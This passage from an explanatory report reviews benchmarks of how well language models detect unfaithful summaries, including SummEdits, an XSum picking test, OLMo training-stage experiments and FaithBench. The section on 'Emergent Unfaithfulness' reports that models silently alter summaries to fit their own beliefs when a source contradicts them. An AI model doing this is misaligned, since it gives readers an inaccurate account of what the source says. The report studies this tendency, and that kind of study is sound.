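| Original summary | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o rewrites directly | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o writes critiques, then rewrites | 78.9 | 85.1 | 80.0 |
| Both models detect, criticize and rewrite | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

Direct rewriting made two of the three sets less faithful, while rewriting from critiques improved all three. In the last row, GPT-4o and Claude first discussed which sentences were unfaithful, then Claude wrote the critiques and GPT-4o made the changes. However, Wadhwa and colleagues found that on human-labelled interview summaries, MiniCheck caught only 64% of unfaithful sentences, and 46% of the sentences it flagged were faithful. Some of the gains in the table may therefore reflect MiniCheck's biases, although GPT-4o's own ratings also favoured the critiques.

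Fixing errors can also make a summary less informative. The easiest way to correct the wrong month in summary B is to delete it, which leaves a faithful summary that no longer gives the closing date. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured this loss using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. When the model revised summaries with the detect, criticize and rewrite method from Wadhwa and colleagues, their faithfulness score rose from 78.0 to 81.2, but the share of key facts they covered fell from 46.4% to 42.8%.

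Yun and colleagues then trained the same small model to consider feedback on faithfulness, completeness and conciseness together, and to question that feedback before acting on it. Its faithfulness score rose to 82.7 and its coverage of key facts to 60.0%. More accurate feedback from a larger model raised the faithfulness score to 84.6. GPT-4o did the scoring, so these numbers also depend on a model's judgment.

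The weakest step in these methods is finding the error. In a sample of 50 rewrites, Wadhwa and colleagues found that GPT-4 carried out 92% of the suggested changes. Wan and colleagues compared model-written critiques with human explanations of the same errors. When the models were told which sentence was unfaithful, GPT-4o named the same error as the human in 95.1% of cases and Claude in 98.5%. When a detector had to find the sentence first, those figures fell to 67.1% and 68.3%. In nearly all of the remaining cases, the detector had missed the error, so there was no critique to act on.

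## SummEdits and the models that scored near chance

Rewriting methods fail mostly because detectors miss errors. The SummEdits benchmark tests detection on its own. In *SUMMEDITS*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) wrote that most language models performed "close to random chance" on it. Some of the models they tested did score that low, but the best ones didn't, and no leading model today seems to.

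### Building the benchmark

The researchers, a team at the software company Salesforce, wanted labels that different people would agree on. Older collections of labelled summaries contained many mistakes, partly because annotators had to read a long document closely to judge each summary. The Salesforce team got many summaries out of each reading by working in three steps:

1. *Check a seed summary.* An annotator read a document and an existing summary of it, called the seed, and rejected the seed if it was unfaithful or badly written. About 58% of the seeds passed.
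2. *Edit it.* GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, produced many slightly different versions of each seed. One prompt asked for changes that kept the summary faithful, and another asked for changes that made it unfaithful.
3. *Label the edits.* The same annotator labelled each new version as faithful, unfaithful or borderline. The team then dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the total.

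Suppose the seed is summary A of the invented swimming pool story, which says the council voted to close the pool in March and will decide in June whether to build another. Changing "close" to "shut" keeps it faithful, and changing "March" to "May" makes it unfaithful. Changing "voted" to "agreed" might be borderline, because some readers would take it to mean nobody objected. An annotator who has just read the story can judge each change in seconds.

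The 6,348 edited summaries cover ten domains: news, podcasts, US bills, chat messages, Shakespeare scenes, scientific abstracts, meetings, earnings calls, and sales calls and sales emails that ChatGPT made up. All the sources were in English, and most had fewer than 2,000 words. At least two people labelled each of 1,419 summaries. With borderline cases excluded, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.92 and was at least 0.87 in every domain.

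GPT-3.5 changed the faithful and unfaithful summaries in SummEdits by about the same amount, so a detector can't do well by measuring how heavily a summary was edited. Laban and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 added and 3.7 deleted words in the faithful versions, and 3.6 added and 3.4 deleted words in the unfaithful ones.

However, the benchmark is less varied than its size suggests. Most domains started with 40 documents, and only 58% of the seeds passed, so the 6,348 summaries probably describe about 230 documents, with about 27 versions of a summary for each. A model that misunderstands one bill can get many answers wrong for the same reason.

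### Which models were near chance

The team tested ten language models with the same short instruction and no examples. The scores are balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 50%.

| Detector | Developer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 90.9% |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 82.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | 71.3% |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 70.7% |
| PaLM 2 Bison | Google | 69.0% |
| Bard | Google | 63.7% |
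| text-davinci-002 | OpenAI | 60.1% |
| Claude 1.3 | Anthropic | 59.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | Open model | 56.1% |
| Command XL | Cohere | 55.1% |
| text-davinci-001 | OpenAI | 51.9% |

Only text-davinci-001, the oldest of the OpenAI models, was barely better than guessing. Command XL and Vicuna were 5 or 6 points above chance. Claude 1.3, text-davinci-002 and Bard did somewhat better, but a detector with a balanced accuracy of 60% would still misjudge about 40% of summaries if half of them were faithful. All six models scored below the 65.7% of QAFactEval, a much smaller program that checks whether a summary and its source give the same answers to a set of questions.

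The other four models beat QAFactEval, and GPT-4 scored far above chance. But some prominent models did badly, including Claude 1.3, which was Anthropic's newest and largest model in May 2023.

A model can score low because it is too strict or too lenient, even if it can tell good summaries from bad ones. Laban and colleagues also tested the models on an older set of dialogue summaries that people had rated from 1 to 5. Claude 1.3 accepted only 1% of the lowest-rated summaries and 46% of the highest-rated ones. It clearly distinguished the two groups, but it rejected more than half of the best summaries, and its balanced accuracy was just 57%. The style of prompt also affected Claude 1.3's average score on a simpler test, which ranged from 72% to 84%.

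By December 2023, the lowest scores came mainly from small or old models. An updated table in Salesforce's *Factual Consistency in Summarization* (2023) lists Google's Gemini Pro at 75.5% and Claude 2.1 at 74.4%. Among small open models, Llama 2 13B scored 58.4%, Mistral 7B 57.8% and Llama 2 7B 50.4%. Llama 2 7B scored exactly 50% in six of the ten domains, which suggests that it gave the same answer every time.

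### Showing GPT-4 the original summary

To find out what made the task hard, the researchers added the seed summary to the end of the source document, so that GPT-4 could compare the edited summary with one that a person had already approved. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 82.4% to 88.9%. The table shows five of the ten domains.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with the original summary | People |
|---|---|---|---|
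| US bills | 71.1% | 85.5% | 87.5% |
| Shakespeare | 84.6% | 96.6% | 96.9% |
| Meetings | 80.4% | 89.9% | 90.7% |
| News | 83.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% |
| Chat messages | 82.9% | 86.3% | 89.4% |
| All ten domains | 82.4% | 88.9% | 90.9% |

GPT-4 still had to judge what each change meant, because the faithful versions also differed from the original and flagging every difference would have scored 50%. But it no longer had to match each statement in the summary to the right part of a long document. Laban and colleagues concluded that this matching was the main difficulty, since GPT-4 usually identified the effect of a change correctly once the change was visible.

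The results by domain fit that explanation. The original summary helped most with bills and Shakespeare, where it is hard to find and interpret the relevant passage, and least with domains such as chat messages. Balanced accuracy, averaged over all the detectors, also rose with the number of error types, from 59.2% for summaries with one type to 74.1% for those with four. A detector only needs to find one error to reach the right verdict, so more errors give it more chances.

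The original summary showed GPT-4 where to look, but it also restated the relevant facts in a short, plain sentence. For a bill, GPT-4 could compare two sentences of ordinary English and ignore the legal text, so some of the improvement may have come from easier reading. Marking the changed words without showing the original summary would have separated the two effects.

GPT-4's score of 82.4% is 8.5 points below the human score of 90.9%, but the annotators had already checked the original summary and could still see it while they judged the edits. GPT-4 had the same help in the second test, where the gap was only 2 points. People would probably score below 90.9% with just the document and an edited summary, but their actual score is unknown.

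### ChatGPT as a writer and as a detector

The first step of building SummEdits also gave some evidence of how faithfully ChatGPT writes summaries. In five domains, the existing summaries were missing or poor, so the researchers had ChatGPT write the seed summaries. Annotators judged 17.8% of these unfaithful, which is roughly 36 summaries at about 40 documents per domain.

The same model, GPT-3.5, was a mediocre detector, with balanced accuracy averaging 72% on the edited summaries in those five domains. ChatGPT wrote faithful summaries 82% of the time, but the two percentages don't show that it was better at writing than at checking, because they measure different things.

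The numbers don't support that comparison. A detector that accepted every seed would also have been right 82% of the time, and the edits often changed difficult details that a writer could have left out.

Laban and colleagues discarded every unfaithful seed summary before they made the edits. The detection test therefore included none of the mistakes ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had made in writing the seeds, so the scores don't show whether it would have caught them. The researchers could have found out by asking it to judge the original seeds, since they already had human labels for them. They warned that SummEdits can't show how faithfully a model writes.

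The 17.8% figure shows that a model can write fluent, mostly accurate summaries and still make errors often enough to need checking. Combined with the detection scores, it suggests that GPT-3.5 would have been unreliable at checking its own summaries. These results don't measure how many of its errors it would have missed.

### Correct verdicts without correct reasons

A detector can also flag an unfaithful summary for a bad reason. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, an earlier version of the same study, Laban and colleagues had annotators read more than 3,600 explanations from sixteen models. The explanations were about one-sentence news summaries with simple errors, such as a changed date, name or pronoun, not about SummEdits.

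In one example, the summary called the television presenter Mary Berry "he". GPT-4 flagged only that error. Claude 1.3 flagged it too, but also flagged the statement that Berry had cited loyalty to the BBC, even though that was in the source. The annotators counted this answer as partially correct. Alpaca wrongly flagged Berry leaving the show as something the article didn't mention.

Only GPT-4, Claude 1.3 and Bard gave correct explanations more than half of the time, and nine of the sixteen models did so less than 10% of the time. MPT-7B-Chat and text-davinci-003 gave correct explanations at similar rates, 21% and 24%, but failed differently. When text-davinci-003 failed, it was much more likely to give no explanation, while MPT-7B-Chat tended to give a plausible but wrong one. The researchers considered the wrong explanation worse because it could mislead a user.

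GPT-3.5 gave better verdicts than Claude 1.3 but only about half as many correct explanations. Averaged over all the prompts, Claude flagged about 84% of the unfaithful summaries and GPT-3.5 about 78%. Claude's verdicts scored lower because it also flagged 28% of the faithful summaries, compared with 13% for GPT-3.5. Those false alarms didn't affect the count of correct explanations, which covered only unfaithful summaries. GPT-3.5 caught nearly as many errors as Claude but correctly explained far fewer, so it often flagged an unfaithful summary without giving a correct reason.

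Another test in the same paper suggests that the models could often detect an error without identifying its kind. The researchers gave them summaries that each contained one of five kinds of error and asked them to flag only one kind. GPT-4 flagged nearly everything, and only 20% to 31% of the summaries it flagged had the right kind of error, compared with 20% if it had flagged every summary. GPT-4 may have ignored the instruction, but either way its flags would not have helped a user find out what was wrong.

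Thorat and colleagues used harder edits in their 2024 benchmark, SummExecEdit. They argued that language models tend to make several trivial changes at once that other models easily notice, and cited GPT-4's 82.4% on SummEdits as an example. They therefore had a model write each edit as an instruction that a program could carry out, which gave them more control over the changes.

The best detection accuracy on SummExecEdit was 73%, even though the models were newer than those in the original SummEdits study. Claude 3 Opus had the best joint score for detection and explanation, 0.49, which means it both caught and correctly explained about half of the errors, with partial credit for partly correct explanations.

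### Newer models on SummEdits

Few published SummEdits scores cover models from 2025 and 2026. The most recent seem to be in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026, on 146 of the benchmark's summaries of chats and meetings, half of them faithful. Asked for a simple verdict on each, the model accepted 91.1% of the faithful summaries and caught 76.0% of the unfaithful ones, a balanced accuracy of about 84%.

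That is far above chance, but surprisingly close to GPT-4's 2023 scores of 82.9% on chats and 80.4% on meetings. GPT-3.5 had scored about 69% on both. This comparison is too limited to show that detectors have hardly improved in three years. With only 73 summaries of each kind, Sonnet 5.5's score could easily be off by 6 points in either direction. The model also had to judge summaries in batches and reply with verdicts alone, and it wasn't the largest Claude model in the study. There was limited room for improvement too, since even people scored only about 90% in these two domains.

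Stricter instructions helped catch more errors but caused more false alarms. When Asgari and colleagues gave Sonnet 5.5 a checklist of ten requirements, it caught 83.6% of the unfaithful summaries but accepted only 76.7% of the faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy fell to about 80%.

Some of Sonnet 5.5's apparent mistakes on SummEdits arose because the checklist and the human annotators had different standards for what counts as faithful. The larger Claude Opus 5.5, which had written the checklist, revised it after seeing 46 labelled summaries. It noted that the annotators had accepted loose phrasing and reasonable interpretations that the original checklist ruled out. With the revised checklist, Sonnet 5.5 accepted 78.4% of the faithful summaries among the remaining 100, up from 72.5%, and caught 81.6% of the unfaithful ones, up from 79.6%.

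No current model seems to have a published score near 50% on SummEdits, so "near chance" no longer fairly describes leading models' performance on it. Detectors can still score near 50% when researchers deliberately select difficult cases. Bao and colleagues built FaithBench from summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and found that most 2024 detectors had accuracies near 50% on it. Those scores are weak evidence of how the same detectors would do on ordinary summaries.

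### Artificial edits and real errors

A common-sense objection to SummEdits is that its errors aren't the kind that writers make. The benchmark was made by using GPT-3.5 to insert errors into correct summaries. In one chat, Ann asks Mike to buy butter, and an unfaithful summary has her asking for ghee. A model summarizing that chat is unlikely to make that mistake.

Real errors tend to be more plausible. RAGTruth is a collection of summaries and answers that language models wrote from given sources, in which people marked the unsupported passages. One question was why the software company Oracle had two chief executives. The sources said only that the founder had stepped down and named two successors. One model added that the arrangement was meant to provide stability and continuity, which sounds reasonable but isn't in the sources.

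If artificial edits were much easier or harder to judge than real errors, a model's scores on the two collections should differ clearly. Sonnet 5.5's balanced accuracy was about 84% on both. On 160 texts from RAGTruth, Asgari and colleagues found that it accepted 80.6% of the faithful ones and caught 88.1% of the unfaithful ones.

The mistakes differed, though. Sonnet 5.5 missed 24% of the artificial edits but only 12% of the real errors, and it rejected more of the faithful texts in RAGTruth. A changed word in a correct sentence may be easier to overlook than an invented clause, so artificial edits could make a detector's recall look worse than it would be in practice.

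This evidence is limited because half of the RAGTruth texts were answers to questions rather than summaries, and all the texts came from models that date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably make fewer obvious errors, and their remaining errors could be harder to catch, so a detector's 88% on the older models' errors may not carry over.

A single model wrote all the edits, which could favour detectors similar to it. Laban and colleagues acknowledged this, but had found that most other models rewrote the whole summary when asked for a small change. GPT-3.5 doesn't seem to have gained much from judging its own edits, since Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro both scored higher. The researchers also found no difference in detectors' scores between seed summaries from ChatGPT and those from elsewhere.

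The high share of unfaithful summaries in SummEdits is a more serious difference from ordinary use. Balanced accuracy corrects for this when it is used to compare detectors, but it doesn't show how often their warnings would be correct in ordinary use. If Sonnet 5.5 had the same detection and false-alarm rates on 1,000 summaries, of which 100 were unfaithful, it would correctly flag 76 and wrongly flag about 80 of the 900 faithful ones. Slightly more than half of its warnings would be false alarms.

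## Picking the right summary among close alternatives

A detector that judges summaries one at a time, as in SummEdits, can score badly just by being too strict or too lenient. Asking it to choose among several summaries of the same text, as in OpenAI's comparison, avoids that problem. In one widely discussed test of this kind, GPT-4 chose correctly only 19% of the time. Much of that failure was probably due to the test's design, because the summaries it counted as correct were often unfaithful themselves.

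### The Generative AI Paradox

The test comes from *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), a study by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. They proposed that models learn to produce good text without learning to understand it equally well. People usually have to understand a kind of text before they can write it at an expert level, but models may not need to, because they train directly on reproducing what people have written.

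The researchers put the hypothesis into a formula. For a task *t*, *g* measures performance at generating text and *u* measures performance at understanding it:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

If a person and a model write equally well, the person should understand better than the model by more than some margin ε. The researchers didn't set a value for ε and required only that it be reasonably large.

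The formula compares models with people, so it doesn't imply that models write better than they check. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable summaries 80% of the time, but the person picks the right summary in 97% of tests and the model in 85%. The hypothesis holds for any ε below 12 points, even though the model scores higher at picking than at writing. The study's image tests showed the same pattern. On one set of prompts, the image generator Midjourney produced a matching picture 71% of the time. The best image-recognition model picked the matching picture out of two 88% of the time, and people 97%.

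The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model beat people at writing but did worse than people at picking the right answer. Both models did so on seven. But when a task had exact constraints, such as a sentence whose third word is "soft", models were often better at checking their own sentences than at writing them.

### GPT-4 on news summaries

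The summarization test used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist. This reference summary counted as the right answer. GPT-4 picked it 100% of the time when the alternatives were easy to rule out and 19% of the time when they were hard to rule out, while people stayed accurate in both cases.

The easy alternatives were reference summaries of other articles. To make the hard ones, the researchers replaced up to two names, dates or similar details in an article with others of the same type from that article. GPT-4 then summarized the altered article. In the swimming pool story, they might change the closing date from March to June, and GPT-4 might write summary B, which says the pool closes in June.

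This method doesn't guarantee an unfaithful summary. If the researchers instead changed the date of the decision about a new pool from June to March, GPT-4 might write only about the closure, and its summary would be faithful to the original story. The researchers had workers check that the wrong options in the image tests were wrong, but they described no such check for the summaries.

They also didn't report how many options each question had, so it is hard to say what guessing would have scored. Guessing would score 50% with two options, 25% with four and 20% with five. GPT-4 answered about 500 questions, so its score of 19% is clearly worse than guessing if there were four options or fewer.

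A score below chance suggests that a model systematically prefers a wrong option. A model that couldn't tell the summaries apart would pick the reference about as often as chance. On a two-option test, a model that scored 19% would score 81% if all its answers were reversed, so it must be responding to some real difference between the summaries.

One such difference is that GPT-4 wrote all the hard alternatives, while journalists wrote the references and the easy alternatives. Moving from easy to hard therefore changed the author as well as the difficulty, and GPT-4 may have preferred its own style. Crowd workers who compared GPT-4's responses with human ones also often preferred GPT-4's, giving reasons such as length, elegance and detail. On SummEdits, where the same model wrote the faithful and unfaithful versions, GPT-4 often noticed a changed detail.

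### When the right answer is unfaithful

XSum takes the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary for the rest of the article, though the sentence wasn't written as a summary. Journalists don't always repeat details from the opening in the body, so the reference often contains facts that the remaining text lacks.

Maynez and colleagues had three annotators check the references for 500 articles. In 76.9% of the references, all three marked at least one word as unsupported. Of all the references, 73.1% added information and 7.4% garbled something in the article. For example, a journalist might write "President Obama" above an article that mentions Obama and the presidency but never says that he holds the office. The researchers presumed the references were true, but many were still unfaithful in the strict sense.

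In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization*, Tam, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2022) later reported even more problems. About 90% of XSum's reference summaries needed editing before the article supported everything in them, compared with about 30% for CNN/Daily Mail, another news collection.

A strict reader who accepted a reference only if the article supported every detail would therefore accept between 10% and 23% of them. GPT-4 chose 19%. The match may be a coincidence, since the alternatives were supposed to be unfaithful too. Even so, a low score on this test isn't necessarily a sign of poor reading.

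Flawed references can't be the whole explanation, because people saw the same references and still chose them. They may have forgiven a plausible extra fact but not a wrong name.

Another experiment in *The Generative AI Paradox* largely avoided the problem by having the models write an article from a reference summary. People checked that the article was acceptable, so it should have supported the reference summary. The models then picked the best summary of the article. They still made frequent errors across the language tasks in this format, and people consistently did better.

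The study still shows that a model could write summaries people liked and yet pick a summary that people rejected. The 19% isn't a usable estimate of how well GPT-4 recognized unfaithful summaries. The study also didn't compare faithful writing with checking, because three workers judged only whether each of GPT-4's summaries was an acceptable response. The human scores came from different people, with journalists writing the summaries and crowd workers doing the picking.

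No one seems to have repeated the XSum test with a current model. The closest recent evidence is Claude Opus 5's success at choosing between nearly identical designs for machine learning experiments.

### Whether models write as faithfully as people

The formula only applies where a model writes at least as well as people do, and comparisons with poor human references can overstate how well models write. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (2023) found that models' summaries were more fluent and factual than the human references. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) made a fairer comparison, using summaries by freelance writers, and found the best model about as good. It also warned that benchmarks scored against poor references would have limited value. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaced the original references with new ones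 written by large models.

The most recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to models. It tested five leading models on five datasets and found that human references were still more informative and faithful. People and model judges preferred the models' summaries mainly for fluency and coherence. If these results are right, the condition in the formula holds for style but not for faithfulness, and a model's weakness at checking is less paradoxical.

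### Measuring preferences without asking

A model's stated choice can depend on the wording of the question. Tam and colleagues avoided this by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each summary, given the article. They corrected the reference summaries first, so every pair had one faithful summary and one unfaithful one.

BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, preferred the faithful summary 72.4% of the time, but this fell to 9.6% when the unfaithful summary consisted of sentences copied from the article. Copied sentences can still mislead, for example if "she" now seems to refer to someone else. The models also preferred copied summaries to corrected references when both were faithful, so they were responding to the copying. BLOOM's 9.6%, like GPT-4's 19%, was far below chance because of a preference that had little to do with faithfulness.

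Models trained on XSum, such as T0 and FLAN-T5, did worse than those that weren't. Tam and colleagues suggested that the unfaithful reference summaries in that training data might be the reason.

In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei and colleagues used a similar score to follow one model through its training. They chose OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers had released versions from four stages:

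- the base model, trained to predict text
- the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses example answers
- the model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers
- the final model, after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

The final model wrote 128 summaries of each document. The researchers labelled these as faithful or unfaithful, kept the documents that had at least one of each, and scored the same summaries with all four versions. Any change in preference therefore came from training and not from different summaries. The score for a summary *y* of a document *x* was:

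s(x, y) = [log P(y | x) − log P(y)] / |y|

The first term is the summary's log-probability given the document, and the second is its log-probability without the document. Their difference measures how much the document raises the summary's probability. Dividing by |y|, the summary's length in tokens, avoids penalizing longer summaries.

The researchers derived two measures from this score. The *Faithful Preference Rate* is the share of pairs in which the faithful summary scores higher than the unfaithful one, so 0.5 means no preference. The *Faithful Preference Gap* is the average score of the faithful summaries minus the average score of the unfaithful ones, and measures how strong the preference is.

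The rate stayed above 0.5 at every stage, so the model favoured faithful summaries overall. But for documents with false or biased claims on safety-related topics, both measures dropped sharply after DPO and only partly recovered. On other topics they dropped little or not at all, and the final model favoured faithful summaries more often than the base model did.

### Favouring faithful summaries but writing unfaithful ones

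The final OLMo model wrote unfaithful summaries of about 13% of the documents that contradicted its beliefs, up from about 6% after SFT and before DPO. For the documents in this group on safety-related topics, the final model's rate was about 19%.

The formula helps explain how a model can favour one summary and write another. Suppose a document reports that the Sun orbits the Earth, and two ten-token summaries have these invented log-probabilities:

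| Summary | With the document | Without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: the Sun orbits the Earth | −14 | −40 | 2.6 |
| Silently corrected: the Earth orbits the Sun | −12 | −20 | 0.8 |

The faithful summary scores higher because the document raises its probability so much. But when the model writes, only the first column matters, and there the corrected summary is about seven times as probable as the faithful one. The score subtracts much of the influence of the model's beliefs, but that influence remains when the model writes. It isn't certain that this happened in the study, because Zahraei and colleagues described the score in words as a plain log-likelihood, without the subtraction.

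They also tested whether the pressure came from a reward model, which scores answers during training. They had Tulu 3's reward model score pairs of template-based answers that differed mainly in whether they reported the document's claim faithfully. It scored the faithful answer higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety-related ones, but in only 23.1% when the document got plain facts wrong. This suggests that it rewarded true answers over faithful ones. A second comparison, using answers written by models, found no significant preference on safety-related topics.

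The researchers repeated the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B's training with faithful summaries as the preferred answers. This reduced the gap in faithfulness between its summaries of documents it agreed with and those it didn't from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers didn't measure whether the change made the model less safe or less capable.

Zahraei and colleagues also tested more directly whether the models could tell what a document says. They gave the models the same documents and asked whether each one supported its main claim, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was always "support". The table compares the gap between agreeable and disagreeable documents in the two tasks, in percentage points.

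| Model | Gap when writing a summary | Gap when judging support |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 21.1 | 4.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 11.6 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3 | 37.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after SFT only | 4.2 | 34.1 |

Aya and OLMo seem able to recognize a faithful summary even when they write an unfaithful one. Their beliefs distorted the summaries they wrote much more than their judgments of summaries, so a separate check could catch some of the errors. But a small gap between the two kinds of document doesn't prove that a model checks well, since it could do equally badly on both.

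Claude and GPT-4o had gaps of similar size in both tasks. If each model also goes wrong on the same documents in both tasks, it would often miss the errors in its own summaries.

The early version of Tulu 3 70B is the clearest example of a model that writes faithful summaries better than it judges them. It faithfully summarized 92.9% of the documents it disagreed with, but its 34.1-point gap in judging means it judged at most 66% of those documents correctly. Ten of the 22 model versions had a larger gap when judging than when writing. Seven of those ten were versions of Tulu 3, so this pattern may come more from how developers trained particular models than from language models in general.

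## FaithBench and the summaries on which detectors disagree

FaithBench contains mistakes that models made when asked to summarize a passage, whereas the unfaithful summaries in SummEdits came from deliberate edits and those in the XSum test came from altered articles. However, Bao and colleagues picked passages whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed on, so neither the detectors' near-chance scores nor the summarizing models' high error rates hold for ordinary summaries.

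### Choosing hard passages

Most of the team worked at Vectara, a company that sells AI tools for searching and summarizing documents. They started from Vectara's public leaderboard, for which dozens of models had already summarized the same passages, and took the summaries by ten models from eight families. Most were small, cheap models, because people use those most. The researchers then ran five popular detectors on the summaries:

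- HHEM-2.1-Open, a small detector trained by Vectara
- True-NLI and TrueTeacher, two detectors from Google
- GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which received a prompt asking for a verdict

FaithBench includes only passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing passages that contained stray captions or advertisements, or that required knowledge of European sports, left 75 passages and 750 summaries. The first version, from 2024, had 660 summaries. Because FaithBench selects whole passages, the detectors may have agreed on up to three of the ten summaries of each passage.

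Half of the passages have between 106 and 380 words, so length isn't what makes them hard. Some were designed to mislead models, for example by putting facts about two unrelated things side by side. One passage said that "Hourglass" is a song by the duo Disclosure and that *Hourglass* is an album by James Taylor. GPT-4o wrote that the song was on the album.

### Four labels

Eleven people, most of them experts in this kind of error, marked every suspect phrase and gave it a label. Two or three of them worked on each summary. A summary's overall label was the worst label given to any phrase in it.

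| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The passage supports everything | |
| Benign | Clearly unfaithful, but true or reasonable enough that a reader would accept it | "President Biden" becomes "Joe Biden" |
| Questionable | People may disagree about whether it is unfaithful | A delay of 2 hours 45 minutes becomes "almost 3 hours" |
| Unwanted | Clearly unfaithful and not benign | People believed the Earth was flat becomes "The Earth was flat" |

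Whether an unsupported detail is benign or unwanted depends partly on whether it is true. In the swimming pool story, the added building date of 1974 could be benign if the pool was built that year but would be unwanted if it wasn't. It is unfaithful either way. When Bao and colleagues scored detectors, they grouped benign summaries with consistent ones and questionable summaries with unwanted ones, so a strict detector that flagged a true but unsupported date would lose points. Ding and colleagues later applied stricter labels to documents from the same leaderboard.

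Including the grey areas lowered the annotators' agreement from an alpha of 0.75 to 0.58 when "questionable" was a third label and benign summaries counted as consistent. With "benign" as the third label instead, alpha was 0.68.

Even those figures come from after the annotators had discussed their differences. When they first worked alone, their agreement could be as low as 0, which is no better than chance. During the discussion, anyone who was confident could keep their original label. Bao and colleagues took the low first-round figures as a sign that even experienced people miss these errors. An expert working alone might therefore also score poorly against the final labels.

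### How often the writers made errors

The table shows the share of each model's 75 summaries that counted as unfaithful under three definitions, for five of the ten models.

| Writer | Unwanted | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.0% | 53.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 61.3% | 82.7% |
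| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 54.7% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.3% | 78.7% | 85.3% |

The definition matters most for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tied for third on unwanted errors but came seventh when benign additions also counted, because it often added things that were true or reasonable. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo differ by only three summaries in the first column.

Some of the same researchers later measured how much the choice of passages raises these rates. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) used an automatic judge to count each model's unfaithful or unusable summaries. For GPT-4o, it counted 29 of 72 on FaithBench passages (40%) and 15 of 150 on articles from RAGTruth (10%). All twelve models in their published comparison did worse on FaithBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, had rates of 25% on FaithBench and 9% on RAGTruth.

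Even 10% may be too high an estimate for everyday articles, because Tamber and colleagues left out RAGTruth articles that six older models had all summarized without error. Newer models still make errors on documents that were not selected for detector disagreement. Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had detector-measured error rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on Vectara's October 2026 leaderboard.

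### Why disagreement pushes scores towards 50%

Bao and colleagues tested 20 combinations of detector and prompt on FaithBench, and balanced accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 62.3%. These scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the passages.

Suppose two detectors each classify 80% of faithful summaries and 80% of unfaithful ones correctly, and their mistakes are independent. The first is right and the second wrong on 16% of summaries (0.8 × 0.2), and the reverse is true on another 16%, so they disagree on 32%. Both would score 50% on a test made only of those summaries, the same as guessing.

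Improving both detectors doesn't raise their average accuracy on the summaries where they disagree. That average is always 50%, because exactly one of two opposite verdicts is correct. Two detectors that are each right 95% of the time would disagree less often, but each would still be right in only half of those cases. If one detector is better than the other, the test makes the gap look larger than it is. Detectors with overall accuracies of 90% and 70% would be right in 79% and 21% of their disagreements.

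The effect is weaker with five detectors. When they split three to two, their average accuracy on that summary is 60% if the majority is right and 40% if it is wrong. For five independent detectors that are each right 80% of the time, the average over all such splits is 56%.

A detector that had no part in the selection would also be less accurate than usual on the selected summaries, though for a different reason. Some summaries are hard for every detector, and these cause most of the disagreements. Suppose each detector is right about 98% of easy summaries and 62% of hard ones, and there are equal numbers of both. Each detector is then right about 80% of summaries overall. But about 92% of the disagreements between any two detectors involve hard summaries, and a third detector would be right about only 65% of the summaries on which the first two disagreed.

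When detectors agree, their verdict is more likely to be right. Hobbs and Hinson ran two commercial detectors on 29,320 claims, 78% of which were supported by their source. Both detectors confidently accepted 5,911 of the claims, and 98.7% of those were supported. People could save time by checking mainly the summaries on which detectors disagree or aren't confident.

### Detectors that took part in the selection

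Bao and colleagues also scored four of the five detectors used to select the summaries. True-NLI got 51.0%, HHEM-2.1-Open 52.0%, TrueTeacher 52.9%, and GPT-4o, with the simpler of two prompts, 56.2%. These scores are biased downwards, so they shouldn't be used to rank the four against detectors that had no role in the selection.

Tamber and colleagues ran a similar set of detectors on FaithBench and on three collections not filtered for detector disagreement. They left out benign and questionable summaries, so these borderline cases can't explain the low scores in the last column. The figures are balanced accuracy.

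| Detector | Helped select FaithBench | Older news summaries | RAGTruth summaries | Meeting summaries | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |
| TrueTeacher | Yes | 77.6% | 61.6% | 57.4% | 53.3% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% |
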